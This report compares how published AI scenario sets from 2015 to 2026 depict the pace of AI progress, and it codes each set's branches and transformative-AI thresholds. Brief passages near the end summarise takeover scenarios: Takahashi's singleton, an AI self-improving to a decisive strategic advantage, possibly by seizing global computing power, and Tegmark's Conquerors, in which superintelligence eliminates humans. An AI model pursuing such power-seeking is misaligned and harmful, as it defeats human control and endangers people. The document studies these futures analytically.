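# Which AI timelines published scenario sets depict, 2015 to 2026

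## What a scenario set is and how its branches are coded

A scenario is a detailed description of one way the future could go. Planners usually write several deliberately different scenarios and ask how a decision they face today would fare in each. Energy companies, climate scientists and defence ministries have long done this. Since the mid-2010s, governments, international bodies, think tanks, consultancies, economists and AI safety researchers have done the same for artificial intelligence. In some of their scenarios, machines come to outperform experts at nearly everything, while in others progress slows or stops.

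A scenario set is two or more contrasting futures that one author or body publishes together. Sets differ in the speeds of AI progress they cover. Officials and managers test their plans against the scenarios they have, so their plans go untested against any speed the set leaves out.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a future that its writers claim is plausible and internally consistent. This is a weaker claim than a forecast, which attaches a probability or a date to an outcome and can later be checked against events. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) defines scenarios as "structured, evidence informed narratives that explore a range of plausible futures" and leaves the likelihood of each one out of scope. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic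 Co-operation and Development (OECD), also attaches no probabilities to its four scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, considered giving likelihoods for its 2025 scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think through each future on its own terms.

The case for using scenarios rests partly on the poor record of forecasting. Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, cites a large survey of AI researchers whose answers differed widely and shifted with the wording of the questions, and a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which the crowd only narrowly beat chance. Another analysis rated Metaculus more favourably but also found that questions about AI are harder than most. Convergence Analysis treats scenarios as a complement to forecasts, because a strategy will probably work in some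 futures and fail in others, and choosing one then requires judging which futures are likelier.

When a scenario set gives no probabilities, readers tend to plan for the scenarios it describes. In practice, they give any future left out of the set a weight of zero, even if the writers never meant to rule it out. The risk grows with the publisher's standing. The Government Office for Science, for instance, hopes that departments across the British government will use its scenarios as a shared baseline.

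### Two ways to build a set

In the simplest method, planners pick the two uncertainties that matter most, give each a pair of opposite outcomes, and cross them in a two-by-two grid. Each of the four cells becomes a scenario. The UK Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) describes the method. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) applies it to AI, crossing the advance of AI with the development of workers' skills to produce four scenarios for 2030. In one, Supercharged Progress, AI makes exponential breakthroughs and most workers are ready to use it.

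A two-by-two set can hardly cover more than two of the four speeds defined below. If one axis is the speed of AI progress, the set has two speeds, each in two scenarios. If neither axis is speed, all four scenarios tend to share a single speed. A set may therefore lack a stall scenario only because the low end of its speed axis was "slow". A set that varies only speed can cover more. Convergence Analysis cites the economist Anton Korinek, who varied only the time until artificial general intelligence and gave it three values: business as usual, about twenty years, and about five years.

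General morphological analysis is the method for problems with many variables. According to Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2002), the astronomer Fritz Zwicky pioneered it to study problems with many dimensions that resist measurement. Analysts list the variables and the possible values of each, then multiply the numbers of values together to get the number of conceivable futures. Nine yes-or-no variables give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. A study by Kilian and colleagues, reviewed by Convergence Analysis, had 14 variables with 47 values in total, which gave over 15 million combinations.

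Reading 15 million futures, or even 512, is impractical, so the analysts compare values in pairs and ask whether both could hold at once. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes this step as weeding out incompatible relationships until a large "problem space" shrinks to a small, consistent "solution space". Nine yes-or-no variables produce 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of values to check, and each impossible pair eliminates a quarter of the combinations (128).

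The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 variables and cut them to nine yes-or-no ones, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the United States leads China by less than a year. Its team then removed combinations that seemed incoherent. For example, it ruled out an all-out AI race between the two countries without automated AI research, because it thought neither government would make AI a national security priority without the gains from such research. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines. The British team behind the 2026 scenarios had used the same technique on its first set, cutting 32 combinations to 13 and then to five.

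But incoherence was only one of the Centre's reasons for dropping a combination. It also left out any future in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it omitted this future "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Where a branch is missing below, the authors may have thought it implausible or of little interest to the intended reader, or they may have wanted fewer scenarios, and they seldom say which.

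A chart does not show how a scenario set was built. The Centre plots its finished scenarios on two axes, speed and concentration of AI development, but it did not build them from a two-by-two grid.

### The four branches

A branch is one of the speeds of AI progress that a set depicts. The four categories of branch follow Hobbs and colleagues, whose scenarios are called Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates.

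- In a stall branch, or plateau, the most capable AI in the final year of the scenario is about as capable as when the authors wrote the set.
- In a slowdown branch AI keeps improving, but clearly more slowly than the trend at the time of writing.
- In a continuation branch that trend holds.
- In an acceleration branch progress outruns the trend, often because AI speeds up AI research.

Hobbs and colleagues define these words with measurable quantities. They use nine OECD indicators, each scored from 1 to 5, with 5 roughly human level, for abilities such as language, problem solving and handling objects. In their stall, all nine scores stay about the same from 2025 to 2030. They also extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI completes more than half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For software work, that length had doubled about every seven months. In the stall,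 it doubles once more. In the slowdown each doubling takes 30% longer, and in the acceleration each comes 10% faster than the last.

The differences compound with each doubling. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take *d*(*rⁿ* − 1)/(*r* − 1) months. With *d* = 7, five years of progress are roughly as follows.

| Branch | Rule | Doublings in 60 months | Task length grows by a factor of |
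|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | One doubling, then none | 1 | 2 |
| Slowdown | Each takes 30% longer than the last (*r* = 1.3) | 4.9 | about 29 |
| Continuation | Each takes 7 months | 8.6 | about 380 |
| Acceleration | Each takes 10% less time than the last (*r* = 0.9) | 18.5 | about 360,000 |

The last row shows the problem with reading that rule literally, since infinitely many doublings would then fit into 70 months. The slowdown row is more instructive because it still includes a 29-fold gain, which is far from a stall and might not seem slow to someone living through it.

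Every definition above refers to the time of writing, so how a branch is coded depends on when its set was written. The Government Office for Science quotes measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in which the software tasks that leading models complete about half the time grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. For Hobbs and colleagues, whose evidence ends in October 2025, a doubling every seven months was a plausible continuation of the trend, but measured against the more recent figures it would be a slowdown. The Office cautions that METR's figures cover software tasks at partial reliability and that AI may progress at a different pace elsewhere. Each set is best coded against the trend its own authors saw. For older sets, written without such measurements, that means relying on their wording about whether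 progress keeps its recent pace.

A scenario can include small improvements and still count as a stall. Hobbs and colleagues describe two variants of their stall scenario, one with better problem solving in narrow fields and one with simple agents that run errands on a computer. Each variant raises a single indicator by one point, and they classify both as Progress Stalls. The same rule applies to other sets, as long as general ability stays the same.

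### Transformative AI and the horizon year

Transformative AI means AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. This definition is too vague for sorting scenarios, since two readers can easily disagree about whether a given future meets it, so this report uses two thresholds instead. AI crosses the broad threshold when it does most human cognitive work at least as well as a typical person, and the strict threshold when it outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work. The Government Office for Science divides its three trajectories in nearly the same way. In the middle one, AI "matches most humans at most cognitive tasks", and in the fastest it "outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks".

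Both thresholds concern what the best systems can do, not how many people use them or what happens to wages or growth. The Office warns that high capability could coexist with low adoption if laws, costs or habits get in the way. A scenario in which AI could do most office work but employers don't let it therefore counts as reaching the broad threshold. A scenario can also reach either threshold even if its robots are clumsy, because both thresholds cover only cognitive work.

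The horizon year is the year in which a scenario ends. Many recent sets end in 2030, so a scenario in them without transformative AI means only that it does not arrive in the few years before then. Some of the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted expect fairly slow progress to 2030 but think AI will reach the level of the acceleration scenario in later decades. The Government Office for Science adds an outlook to 2040 to each of its scenarios, and in the slowest, Slow Burn, it suggests that developers may later find new designs that take institutions by surprise. Neither publication claims that transformative AI will never come.

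A short horizon makes it easy to include a future without transformative AI. A scenario set published in 2026 needs only four years without a breakthrough if it ends in 2030, but if it ends in 2050, it needs an argument about limits that would keep AI below the threshold for twenty-four years. Including such a future is therefore less significant in the 2030 set, and any comparison between sets has to account for the horizon year.

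### Two different omissions

A no-transformative-AI branch is a scenario in which AI has not reached the stated threshold by the horizon year. It can be a stall or a slowdown. Under the strict threshold, a continuation may also qualify. One example is the middle trajectory of the British scenarios, in which AI matches most people but does not outperform experts at nearly everything.

A scenario set can include futures without transformative AI and still not include a stall, as the Government Office for Science's 2026 set does. In two of its five scenarios, progress slows and AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030, so both are futures without transformative AI under either threshold. Progress does not stall in any of the five. The set scores capability from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 "still results in AI systems that are substantially more capable than those available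 today". In the Slow Burn scenario, AI writes nearly all code.

As long as AI at the time of writing is below the threshold for transformative AI, every stall is also a future without transformative AI, but many futures without transformative AI are not stalls. A set with no future without transformative AI therefore has no stall either, so in any list of sets, the number that omit a stall is at least as large as the number that omit a future without transformative AI. A large gap between the two counts would mean that authors readily imagine disappointing progress but seldom imagine no progress. The omission rate is the share of coded sets that lack a given branch, and this report always gives it as a count out of a named list.

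A government using a scenario set with no slow-progress branch may overspend on preparing for upheaval. If the set has no branch in which progress stalls, the government may never ask what would happen to a hospital system or pension fund that relied on steady improvement and had much the same AI in 2030 as at the start.

### Which works count

The comparison includes works from 2015 to 2026 that have a public text, a named publisher, and a stated or inferable horizon year. AI capability must also be the work's subject or one of its main variables, which excludes, for instance, a set about the future of cities in which AI is only part of the background.

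This report marks two kinds of work separately. One is the single-path scenario, a detailed future published alone or with several endings to the same timeline. The Centre for Future Generations makes the same distinction when it contrasts multi-branch sets with *What 2026 looks like*, a 2021 story by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that follows one timeline. The Centre's own scenarios form a set because they run at different speeds and lead to contrasting futures, though some share their opening years.

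The other kind is the conditional set, which assumes advanced AI from the start and varies only what follows. The three scenarios that the AI company Anthropic sketched in its *Core Views on AI Safety*, as Convergence Analysis recounts them, come close to this. They differ in whether making AI safe is easy, intermediate or close to impossible, not in how fast AI progresses. Leaving out a stall is not a fault in a conditional set, because the set addresses a different question. Counts keep conditional sets and single-path scenarios separate from the rest.

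The comparison covers ten selected works. Other scenario sets exist, surely including some in languages other than English, so a count such as "four of ten" applies only to these ten.

### An invented set, coded step by step

Suppose a ports ministry publishes a set called *Four Tides* in January 2026, with four scenarios that end in December 2030. At the time of writing, the best AI completes two-hour software tasks half the time, and the task length it can handle at that success rate doubles every seven months. If that trend continued for five years, the length would reach about 760 hours.

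The set qualifies because it is public, has a publisher, a date and a horizon year, and contains scenarios that differ in AI capability. It is not conditional, because the ministry varies the speed of progress. Each scenario is then coded for what the best AI can do in the horizon year. The coding records whether that capability is about the same as when the set was written and, if not, whether it is below, on or above the trend. It also records whether the capability passes either threshold.

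Cold Market counts as a slowdown rather than a stall, even though investors flee in 2027, AI companies go bankrupt and ports cancel their automation projects. The ministry writes that the best models in 2030 complete 40-hour tasks, which are twenty times as long as those at the start but far short of 760 hours. The scenario reaches neither threshold because AI still cannot do most office work.

Steady Hand is easier to code. Progress continues at the same pace, and by 2030 AI does most cognitive work as well as a typical employee, though specialists are still better. This makes it a continuation that meets the broad threshold but not the strict one. In Runaway, AI takes over much of AI research in 2028 and outperforms experts at almost everything by 2030, so it is an acceleration that meets both thresholds.

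High Shelf is hard to code because progress runs exactly on trend until the end of 2027 and then halts completely, which the ministry describes as a plateau. Hobbs and colleagues also note that AI could advance rapidly to 2027 and then stop. Two years on trend bring about 3.4 doublings, so the length of task the best AI can complete grows elevenfold to 22 hours in 2027 and is still 22 hours in 2030. High Shelf counts as a slowdown because its end point is far below the trend. It is not a stall under the definition above, because AI in the horizon year is clearly more capable than when the ministry wrote. It reaches neither threshold, because the ministry writes that AI still could not do most office work in 2027.

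Branches are judged by their end point because authors describe the horizon year in far more detail than the road to it, so this is the only comparison that works across many sets. This method can hide a complete halt, which a planner may want to know about, so a note in the last column of the table records it. Branches with a halt also need a separate check of whether AI crossed the threshold before progress stopped. If AI in High Shelf had learned to do most cognitive work by 2027 and then stopped improving, the branch would depict both transformative AI and a plateau.

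Some scenarios give no indication of what AI could do, so they are coded "unclear" and counted separately. One of the ministry's scenarios would have been coded this way if it had described only cargo volumes and unemployment.

| Set | Publisher | Date | Horizon year | Branches present | Transformative AI by the horizon | Stated cause of any stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Four Tides* (invented) | Imaginary ports ministry | January 2026 | 2030 | Slowdown (Cold Market, High Shelf), continuation (Steady Hand), acceleration (Runaway); no stall | Broad threshold: Steady Hand, Runaway. Strict threshold: Runaway | No stall; High Shelf has a halt after 2027, cause not stated |

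*Four Tides* would count as omitting a stall but including futures without transformative AI, of which it has two.

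## Scenarios from foresight bodies and consultancies, 2015 to 2022

Between 2017 and 2021, five organisations that study work, the economy or geopolitics published scenario sets in which new technology, including AI, helps to shape the future. All five wrote before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and brought AI to a mass audience. They mostly wanted to know what would happen to jobs or to the balance of power between countries, so they wrote much more about how employers, workers and voters would respond to new machines than about what the best machines would be able to do. This makes their sets hard to assign to the four branches, which depend only on what the best AI can do.

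### Slow progress and slow uptake

Futures in a scenario set can differ in what the best AI can do in the horizon year (a capability branch) or in how widely people use AI, whatever the best systems can do (an adoption branch). Authors may call either kind "slow". For example, a hospital's doctors might still read every scan themselves in 2030 because no software reads scans well enough, or because the regulator won't license excellent software that already exists. A new licensing rule would change the hospital quickly only in the second case. A future with highly capable AI that hardly anyone uses therefore still counts as a continuation or an acceleration.

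The World Economic Forum's *Eight Futures of Work* (2018), written with the Boston Consulting Group, presents scenarios that end in 2030 and combine three variables. Technological change is steady or accelerated, workers' learning is slow or fast, and workers' movement between places is low or high. The Forum kept all eight combinations, though it notes that the variables interact. Rapid technological change, for example, may push people to learn faster.

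In the "steady" scenarios, technological change and diffusion both continue at the pace of recent years or more slowly. In the "accelerated" ones, both speed up significantly. The set therefore does not distinguish a slowdown from a continuation, and change and diffusion always move together. If the World Economic Forum had treated them separately, it would have had four variables and sixteen scenarios. The eight additional scenarios would have machines improving quickly while firms are slow to adopt them, or machines improving slowly while firms quickly adopt existing technology. The Forum's 2026 set, by contrast, has the advance of AI as an axis.

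In the Forum's four steady scenarios (Workforce Autarkies, Mass Movement, Empowered Entrepreneurs and Skilled Flows), machines have automated manual and routine tasks on a large scale. They have barely affected most medium- and high-skilled jobs, especially those that involve complex tasks or non-cognitive skills, such as patience and getting on with people. In the four accelerated scenarios, machines can also do non-routine tasks, including some that need non-cognitive skills. Automation goes furthest in two of these, Robot Replacement and Polarized World. Workers fail to keep up, employers automate even more, and a few managers run the robots and algorithms that do most of the world's production and distribution.

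That sounds like transformative AI, but the Forum describes the machines in almost the same words in the other two accelerated scenarios, Productive Locals and Agile Adapters. Outcomes differ there because workers learn fast and employers want them alongside the machines. All four scenarios therefore need the same code, which is "unclear" for the broad threshold. Nothing in the set suggests that AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work, and the Forum never mentions general AI, meaning AI that can do the full range of mental tasks people can.

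The technology variable may also not measure capability at all. The Forum thinks the most likely future is a mixture, with different scenarios playing out at the same time in different regions, industries and age groups. Uptake can vary in that way, since one country may automate its warehouses years before its neighbour, but the world's best AI has only one level of capability at any moment. If steady and accelerated change can both be true in 2030, the variable must at least partly measure uptake. The steady scenarios don't necessarily imply improving capability either, because firms could have automated much routine work by 2030 using only the machines of 2018. The Forum rules out a stall only through its definition, in which technological change continues. Coding the steady group as continuation and the other as acceleration is reasonable but tentative.

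### A set that keeps the two apart

The Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA), a British charity, published *The Four Futures of Work* a year later. In it, Dellot, Mason and Wallace-Stephens (2019) treat capability and adoption as separate uncertainties in scenarios for the British labour market in 2035, which they wrote with help from the engineering firm Arup. They drafted twelve scenarios using morphological analysis and kept the four they found most compelling.

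Their uncertainties include progress in AI, robotics, self-driving vehicles and several other technologies. Another is adoption, which depends on customers, workers, regulators and costs. They point out that Britain's National Health Service still relied on fax machines, and that only one in seven British business leaders was investing in AI or robots or planned to soon. In Las Vegas, a union had threatened a strike by 50,000 workers to win protection against automation. Other uncertainties include the global economy, migration, the strength of trade unions and attitudes to work.

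The four scenarios happen to fill all four combinations of progress and uptake, which makes the set useful for showing the difference between them.

| | Wide uptake | Limited uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Big Tech Economy: most technologies develop rapidly, and unemployment creeps up | Empathy Economy: technology advances quickly, but firms and unions manage automation and keep it modest |
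| Moderate or little progress | Precision Economy: progress is moderate, but sensors and rating systems spread through workplaces | Exodus Economy: a crash like that of 2008 dries up funding for innovation |

The Empathy Economy and the Exodus Economy might look alike if judged only by the number of jobs lost to machines, but the Exodus Economy has much less technology available. In the Empathy Economy, the technology exists, and automation could spread quickly if firms stopped consulting the unions. The Precision Economy is the reverse of the Empathy Economy: its technology is fairly ordinary but changes working life a great deal because it is everywhere.

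Dellot and colleagues compare the speeds of progress only with one another, not with a measured trend. Moderate progress probably means that the existing trend continues, and fast progress that it accelerates.

The Exodus Economy is the only scenario in the five sets that might depict a stall. In the report, funding for innovation dries up and Britain stays trapped in low skills, low productivity and low pay, which could describe a slowdown instead. Lockey (2019), who headed the RSA's Future Work Centre, is more explicit in *What do RSA Fellows think of the future of work?*, where he sums up the scenario as a recession that causes "technological progress to stall". By his wording it is a stall branch, with a lack of money as the stated cause.

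I would not put much weight on that code. The scenarios are about Britain, but the leading technology companies in the RSA's account are American and Chinese, so British firms might stop investing in AI while laboratories elsewhere carried on. The history of robotics also suggests that a crash is more likely to delay progress than end it. Dellot and colleagues cite International Federation of Robotics figures that show investment in robots almost stopping between 2008 and 2011. Average annual sales from 2011 to 2017 were then 236,000, double the 2005 to 2008 level. For AI to stall until 2035, a recession or its after-effects would have to hold it back for far longer than robot investment paused.

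Dellot and colleagues also had technical grounds for depicting a stall. They report that many experts thought progress in deep learning, the method behind most of the recent advances in AI, was slowing. The scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus had warned that such systems could not represent cause and effect, and others complained that small changes to an image could cause errors. But Dellot and colleagues also mention new designs called capsule networks, which many hoped would learn from fewer examples. The RSA attributes its slowest scenario to the economy, although doubts about the limits of deep learning could have justified a longer plateau than a recession can.

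The RSA's report discusses general AI mainly as an example of bad prediction, citing the 1970 claim by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. None of the four scenario summaries mentions such a machine. In the Big Tech Economy, AI makes legal and financial advice affordable to people on low incomes, which might or might not meet the broad threshold. The scenario does not seem to meet the strict threshold, because unemployment only creeps up, and it would probably rise faster if companies widely used AI that outperformed nearly all experts.

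### Futures that differ in politics and values

Two of the five sets have no variable for the speed of AI progress. PwC's *Workforce of the future* (2017) describes four "worlds" of work in 2030. They differ along two axes, one from collectivism to individualism and the other from a few giant companies to many small ones. Advances in automation, robotics and AI are background to all four. PwC argues that the outcome depends less on innovation than on how people decide to use it.

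The scenarios differ in how people adopt AI. In the Red World, small firms race to serve niche markets, and automation and outsourcing have replaced the personnel department. In the Yellow World, people value fairness and human work, and they resist automation. A taxi company gives in to public pressure and adds a "human driver please" option to its app, which implies that cars can drive themselves. Shoppers look for a quality mark that guarantees no machine took part in production. AI still handles back-office work, so people have chosen to keep it out of the rest of the economy.

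PwC sorts AI into three levels. Assisted intelligence improves what people already do, as satellite navigation does. Augmented intelligence lets them do new things, such as run a ride-sharing business. Autonomous intelligence acts on its own, as a self-driving car would. PwC expects autonomous systems to take over decisions and asks whether people will still have a place at work. But it doesn't say which of its worlds reach that level by 2030, or how far AI advances in each after 2017, so nobody can assign a branch to any of them.

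In each of PwC's worlds, companies still compete for scarce skilled people, and in the Yellow World a guild of data analysts has more than 18 million members in 2030. AI has therefore probably not reached the strict threshold of outperforming experts at nearly all cognitive work. This inference is weakest in the Yellow World, where people may simply prefer to employ one another. It is unclear whether AI has reached the broad threshold in any of the worlds, and PwC does not mention general AI.

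The set's history supports reading it as a study of social attitudes. PwC began the work in 2007 with a research institute at Oxford and described three worlds, one of them fragmented. By 2017 it had split the fragmented world into Red and Yellow. In 2007 PwC had thought a world as aggressive as Red, or as devoted to social good as Yellow, too far-fetched to stand alone, and ten years later it thought either could happen. It noted that the digital platforms it had described in 2007 were now everywhere, but it added no world in which technology itself moved faster or slower.

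The US National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range analysis for the American government, has published a Global Trends report every four years since 1997. The seventh edition, *Global Trends 2040*, came out in 2021 and has five scenarios for 2040: Renaissance of Democracies, A World Adrift, Competitive Coexistence, Separate Silos, and Tragedy and Mobilization. The analysts start from structural forces in demographics, the environment, economics and technology, then study how these combine with other pressures on societies, states and the international system, and write the scenarios last.

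In the scenarios of the National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040*, technology matters mostly as a cause of political change. The summary of Renaissance of Democracies links the revival of open democracies to rapid technological advances. Aftergood (2021), in *A Resurgence of Democracy in 2040?*, called this the one optimistic scenario among mostly grim ones. But "rapid" describes technology as a whole, so it is unclear whether the best AI of 2040 matches an office worker or a Nobel laureate. The other scenario titles describe relations between states and give even less information about AI. The set is therefore unclear on both branches and thresholds.

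Axios' *The global future is looking dark and stormy* (2021), a news article on the report, lists a leap to true artificial general intelligence among the surprises that would mean "all bets for the future" are off, alongside a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and a much worse pandemic. If that is right, all five futures take place in a world without general AI and are, by implication, no-transformative-AI branches. But the list is Axios's own, so it is too weak as evidence of the report's intended assumptions to use for coding.

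### General AI inside a scenario

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, included general AI in its scenarios. Its *Work/Technology 2050* (2019) has three scenarios, called It's Complicated, Political/Economic Turmoil and If Humans Were Free. An earlier draft, *Future Work/Tech 2050 Global Scenarios* (2016), summarizes the third. Governments anticipate the effects of artificial general intelligence, work out how to phase in a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and encourage self-employment. Artists and entertainers help people stop defining themselves by their jobs.

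The scenarios seem to differ in how well governments prepare. The draft stresses that governments "did anticipate" general AI in the hopeful future, which implies another future in which they did not, and the title Political/Economic Turmoil fits that description. If both futures contain general AI, they resemble a conditional set, since the technology is the same and only the response differs. It's Complicated is harder to place because it opens by recalling that many people early in the century expected AI to cause mass unemployment, which does not show how capable AI has become by 2050.

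General AI would meet the broad threshold almost by definition. Whether it would meet the strict one depends on whether "general" means as good as most people or better than experts. The speed of progress is harder to code, because the draft doesn't make clear whether general AI by 2050 would be a continuation or an acceleration of progress as it looked in 2016. In the Forum's set, readers can roughly code the speed but not the threshold.

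The Millennium Project's longer horizon may explain some of the difference. It looked 31 years ahead from 2019, while the other four sets looked 12 to 19 years ahead from publication. Over a longer period, scenario writers can include general AI without claiming that it is close. Five sets are too few to separate this effect from differences in outlook, and the Millennium Project may have taken general AI more seriously whatever its horizon.

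According to The Millennium Project, participants in some 30 national workshops discussed what their countries should do about the problems raised in these scenarios. The organisers condensed hundreds of suggestions into 93 actions, and international panels of experts rated each for feasibility and effectiveness. None of the three scenarios depicted AI that stopped improving, so participants worried about that would have had to raise it themselves.

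Only the sets from the Forum and the RSA give enough detail to code the speed of progress.

| Set | Publisher | Date | Horizon year | Branches present | Transformative AI by the horizon | Stated cause of any stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Workforce of the future* | PwC | 2017 | 2030 | Unclear; the four worlds share one technological background | Broad threshold: unclear. Strict threshold: probably none | No stall described |
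| *Eight Futures of Work* | World Economic Forum | January 2018 | 2030 | Tentative: continuation (four steady scenarios, which may include a slowdown), acceleration (four accelerated scenarios); no stall | Broad threshold: unclear in the accelerated scenarios. Strict threshold: none | No stall |
| *The Four Futures of Work* | RSA | March 2019 | 2035 | Tentative: stall (Exodus, possibly a slowdown), continuation (Precision), acceleration (Big Tech, Empathy) | Broad threshold: unclear in Big Tech and Empathy. Strict threshold: probably none in Big Tech, unclear in Empathy | Recession that dries up funding for innovation |
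| *Work/Technology 2050* | The Millennium Project | 2019 | 2050 | Unclear | Broad threshold: If Humans Were Free, probably Political/Economic Turmoil; It's Complicated unclear. Strict threshold: unclear | None identified |
| *Global Trends 2040* | National Intelligence Council | 2021 | 2040 | Unclear | Unclear | None identified |

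## Scenarios from AI researchers and safety writers, 2015 to 2022

Unlike most foresight bodies, the Millennium Project included general AI in its scenarios for the future of work. Between 2017 and 2022, several people who studied AI or worried about its dangers published scenarios mainly about general AI. They differed over who would control it and whether people would survive it. Only the Japanese researcher Koichi Takahashi gave a technical reason why it might never exist.

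Some of them also looked much further ahead. Takahashi names no final year, and the physicist Max Tegmark covers ten thousand years. Over a period that long, a recession like the one in the RSA's Exodus Economy would be a brief delay.

### Machines that never reach human level

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, by Takahashi (2018), who works at the research institute RIKEN and at Keio University, sorts the long-term future of AI into four outcomes. The comparison dates the paper to 2018 because Takahashi presented it in Japanese that June and published a revised version in a Japanese AI journal that November. The English translation dates from February 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

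- In the singleton scenario, one AI keeps improving itself until it gains a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term, and Takahashi defines it as having an effective answer to every possible move by an opponent.
- In the multipolar scenario, a singleton is technically possible, but treaties or other outside forces halt the improvement of AI agents before any of them gains that advantage. A singleton may still emerge later.
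- In the ecosystem scenario, the agents reach a limit before any of them can dominate. They come to depend on one another, and people depend on them so heavily that nobody can switch them off, much like the power grid today.
- In the upper-bound scenario, machines that humans design never get past a level below our own and never learn to act without instructions.

Takahashi lists six constraints and asks which of them AI will overcome. The first is autonomy, by which he means the ability to cope with a wide range of situations, including unexpected ones. He does not think physics rules this out, because a system that computes the same things as the connections in a human brain should have the same abilities. But nobody knows what it would cost to build, or how much of human versatility comes from having a body and learning through it.

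The second constraint is a machine's ability to improve its own design. Engineers who cannot build a human-level machine directly might still build one that improves itself past that level, so the upper-bound scenario requires both routes to fail. Self-improvement is much easier if the design divides into modules. Suppose a machine has ten parts, each with 100 possible versions. If it can improve each part separately, it has 1,000 versions to test, but if the parts only work or fail together, it has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, designs to search. According to Takahashi, nobody has tested whether a design with nearly separable parts can reach human-level intelligence.

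The third constraint is energy. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a minimum known as the Landauer limit. Takahashi estimates that a low-precision arithmetic operation must therefore use about 10⁻¹⁸ joules. His formula actually gives a tenth of that or less, which makes the constraint looser. The brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules each, so physics allows an affordable device that computes as much as a brain. Going far beyond human performance on conventional computers would take a lot of energy. Computers that lose no information, such as some quantum and DNA designs, would not be subject to the limit, but he does not know when anyone will build them.

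The fourth constraint is the time it takes to develop new hardware. An AI that has already optimized its software needs better hardware to improve much further on the same resources. Hardware based on new physical effects requires experiments, which last as long as the physical processes being tested. Simulating matter in enough detail to discover something new generally takes longer than the real event.

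The fifth constraint concerns competition among many agents, where an AI gains an advantage by predicting what the others will do. The computing power needed for prediction often grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If it doubles with each further step ahead, an AI with a thousand times more computing power than its rivals can predict only about ten steps further. Takahashi concludes that a small lead is not enough for dominance, but that an AI that gains a large temporary lead by luck could make it permanent before the others catch up.

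The last constraint is distance. No signal travels faster than light, which needs about 67 milliseconds to cover the 20,000 kilometres to the far side of the Earth. A question and its answer would therefore take at least 134 milliseconds, longer than the roughly 100 milliseconds the human brain takes to respond. An AI spread across the planet could let its copies act independently, but the copies would then have to agree on what each had seen. Takahashi cites distributed computing theorems that show limits on how quickly a network can guarantee such agreement.

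A singleton has to overcome or avoid all six constraints. It could seize most of the world's computing power, where it would face competition and distance, or redesign its own hardware, where it would be slowed by experiments. The choice between a singleton and a multipolar world may depend on whether designers can curb an AI's tendency to gather resources. The ecosystem scenario requires only autonomy, and Takahashi expects autonomous machines to spread quickly because they would be profitable.

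The scenarios in this set differ on whether transformative AI arrives. It does not arrive in the upper-bound scenario, and it may not in the ecosystem scenario, since Takahashi allows the agents there to be below, at or above human level. But the upper-bound scenario is not clearly a stall, because machines could improve enormously after 2018 before they reached the ceiling. The multipolar scenario includes a halt, but only after AI has passed the strict threshold.

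His two descriptions of the upper-bound scenario also differ slightly. In the abstract, machines stay at a "sub-human level" of cognition, while in the body of the paper they cannot act without instructions. An AI that drafted excellent contracts on request but did nothing unprompted would fit the second description and might still do most office work. Therefore, only the first description justifies coding the scenario as below both thresholds.

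Takahashi begins by assuming that any technology physics permits will arrive if someone invests enough, and that someone will build whatever is profitable. Under these assumptions, a funding crisis could delay advanced AI, but only a fundamental limit or a cost that no investor would find worthwhile could prevent it. This suits his aim of identifying branch points rather than forecasting, but it leaves out a ten-year plateau, which a ministry might want to plan for.

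### Futures that people choose

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes twelve "aftermath" scenarios for the next ten thousand years. Tegmark says nobody knows how the race towards general AI will unfold. He thinks "what will happen?" is the wrong question because people are building AI themselves and can influence what it becomes. He wants readers to decide which aftermath they would like and then work towards it.

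Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) reports the first 14,866 public responses to questions such as whether people want superintelligence (general intelligence far beyond the human level) and who should control it.

Eight of the twelve scenarios contain superintelligence. In Libertarian Utopia, it lives peacefully alongside humans because everyone respects property rights. In Enslaved God, humans confine it and use its inventions, and in Conquerors, it gets rid of humans. In the other four scenarios, nobody builds it. Conn (2017) explains why for three of them in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute. In 1984, a surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research. In Reversion, society returns to a pre-technological way of life, like that of the Amish. In Self-Destruction, humanity dies out first, perhaps in a nuclear war. In the fourth, Egalitarian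 Utopia, property has been abolished, and a chapter summary by Innovation Vista says that people there lack an incentive to build superintelligence.

Superintelligence does not arrive in some of the twelve scenarios in *Life 3.0*, and the reason is always human choice or catastrophe. In none of them do people try for centuries to build it and fail. Tegmark says that his list is not exhaustive, though he chose it to span the spectrum of possibilities. The list does not include Takahashi's upper-bound scenario.

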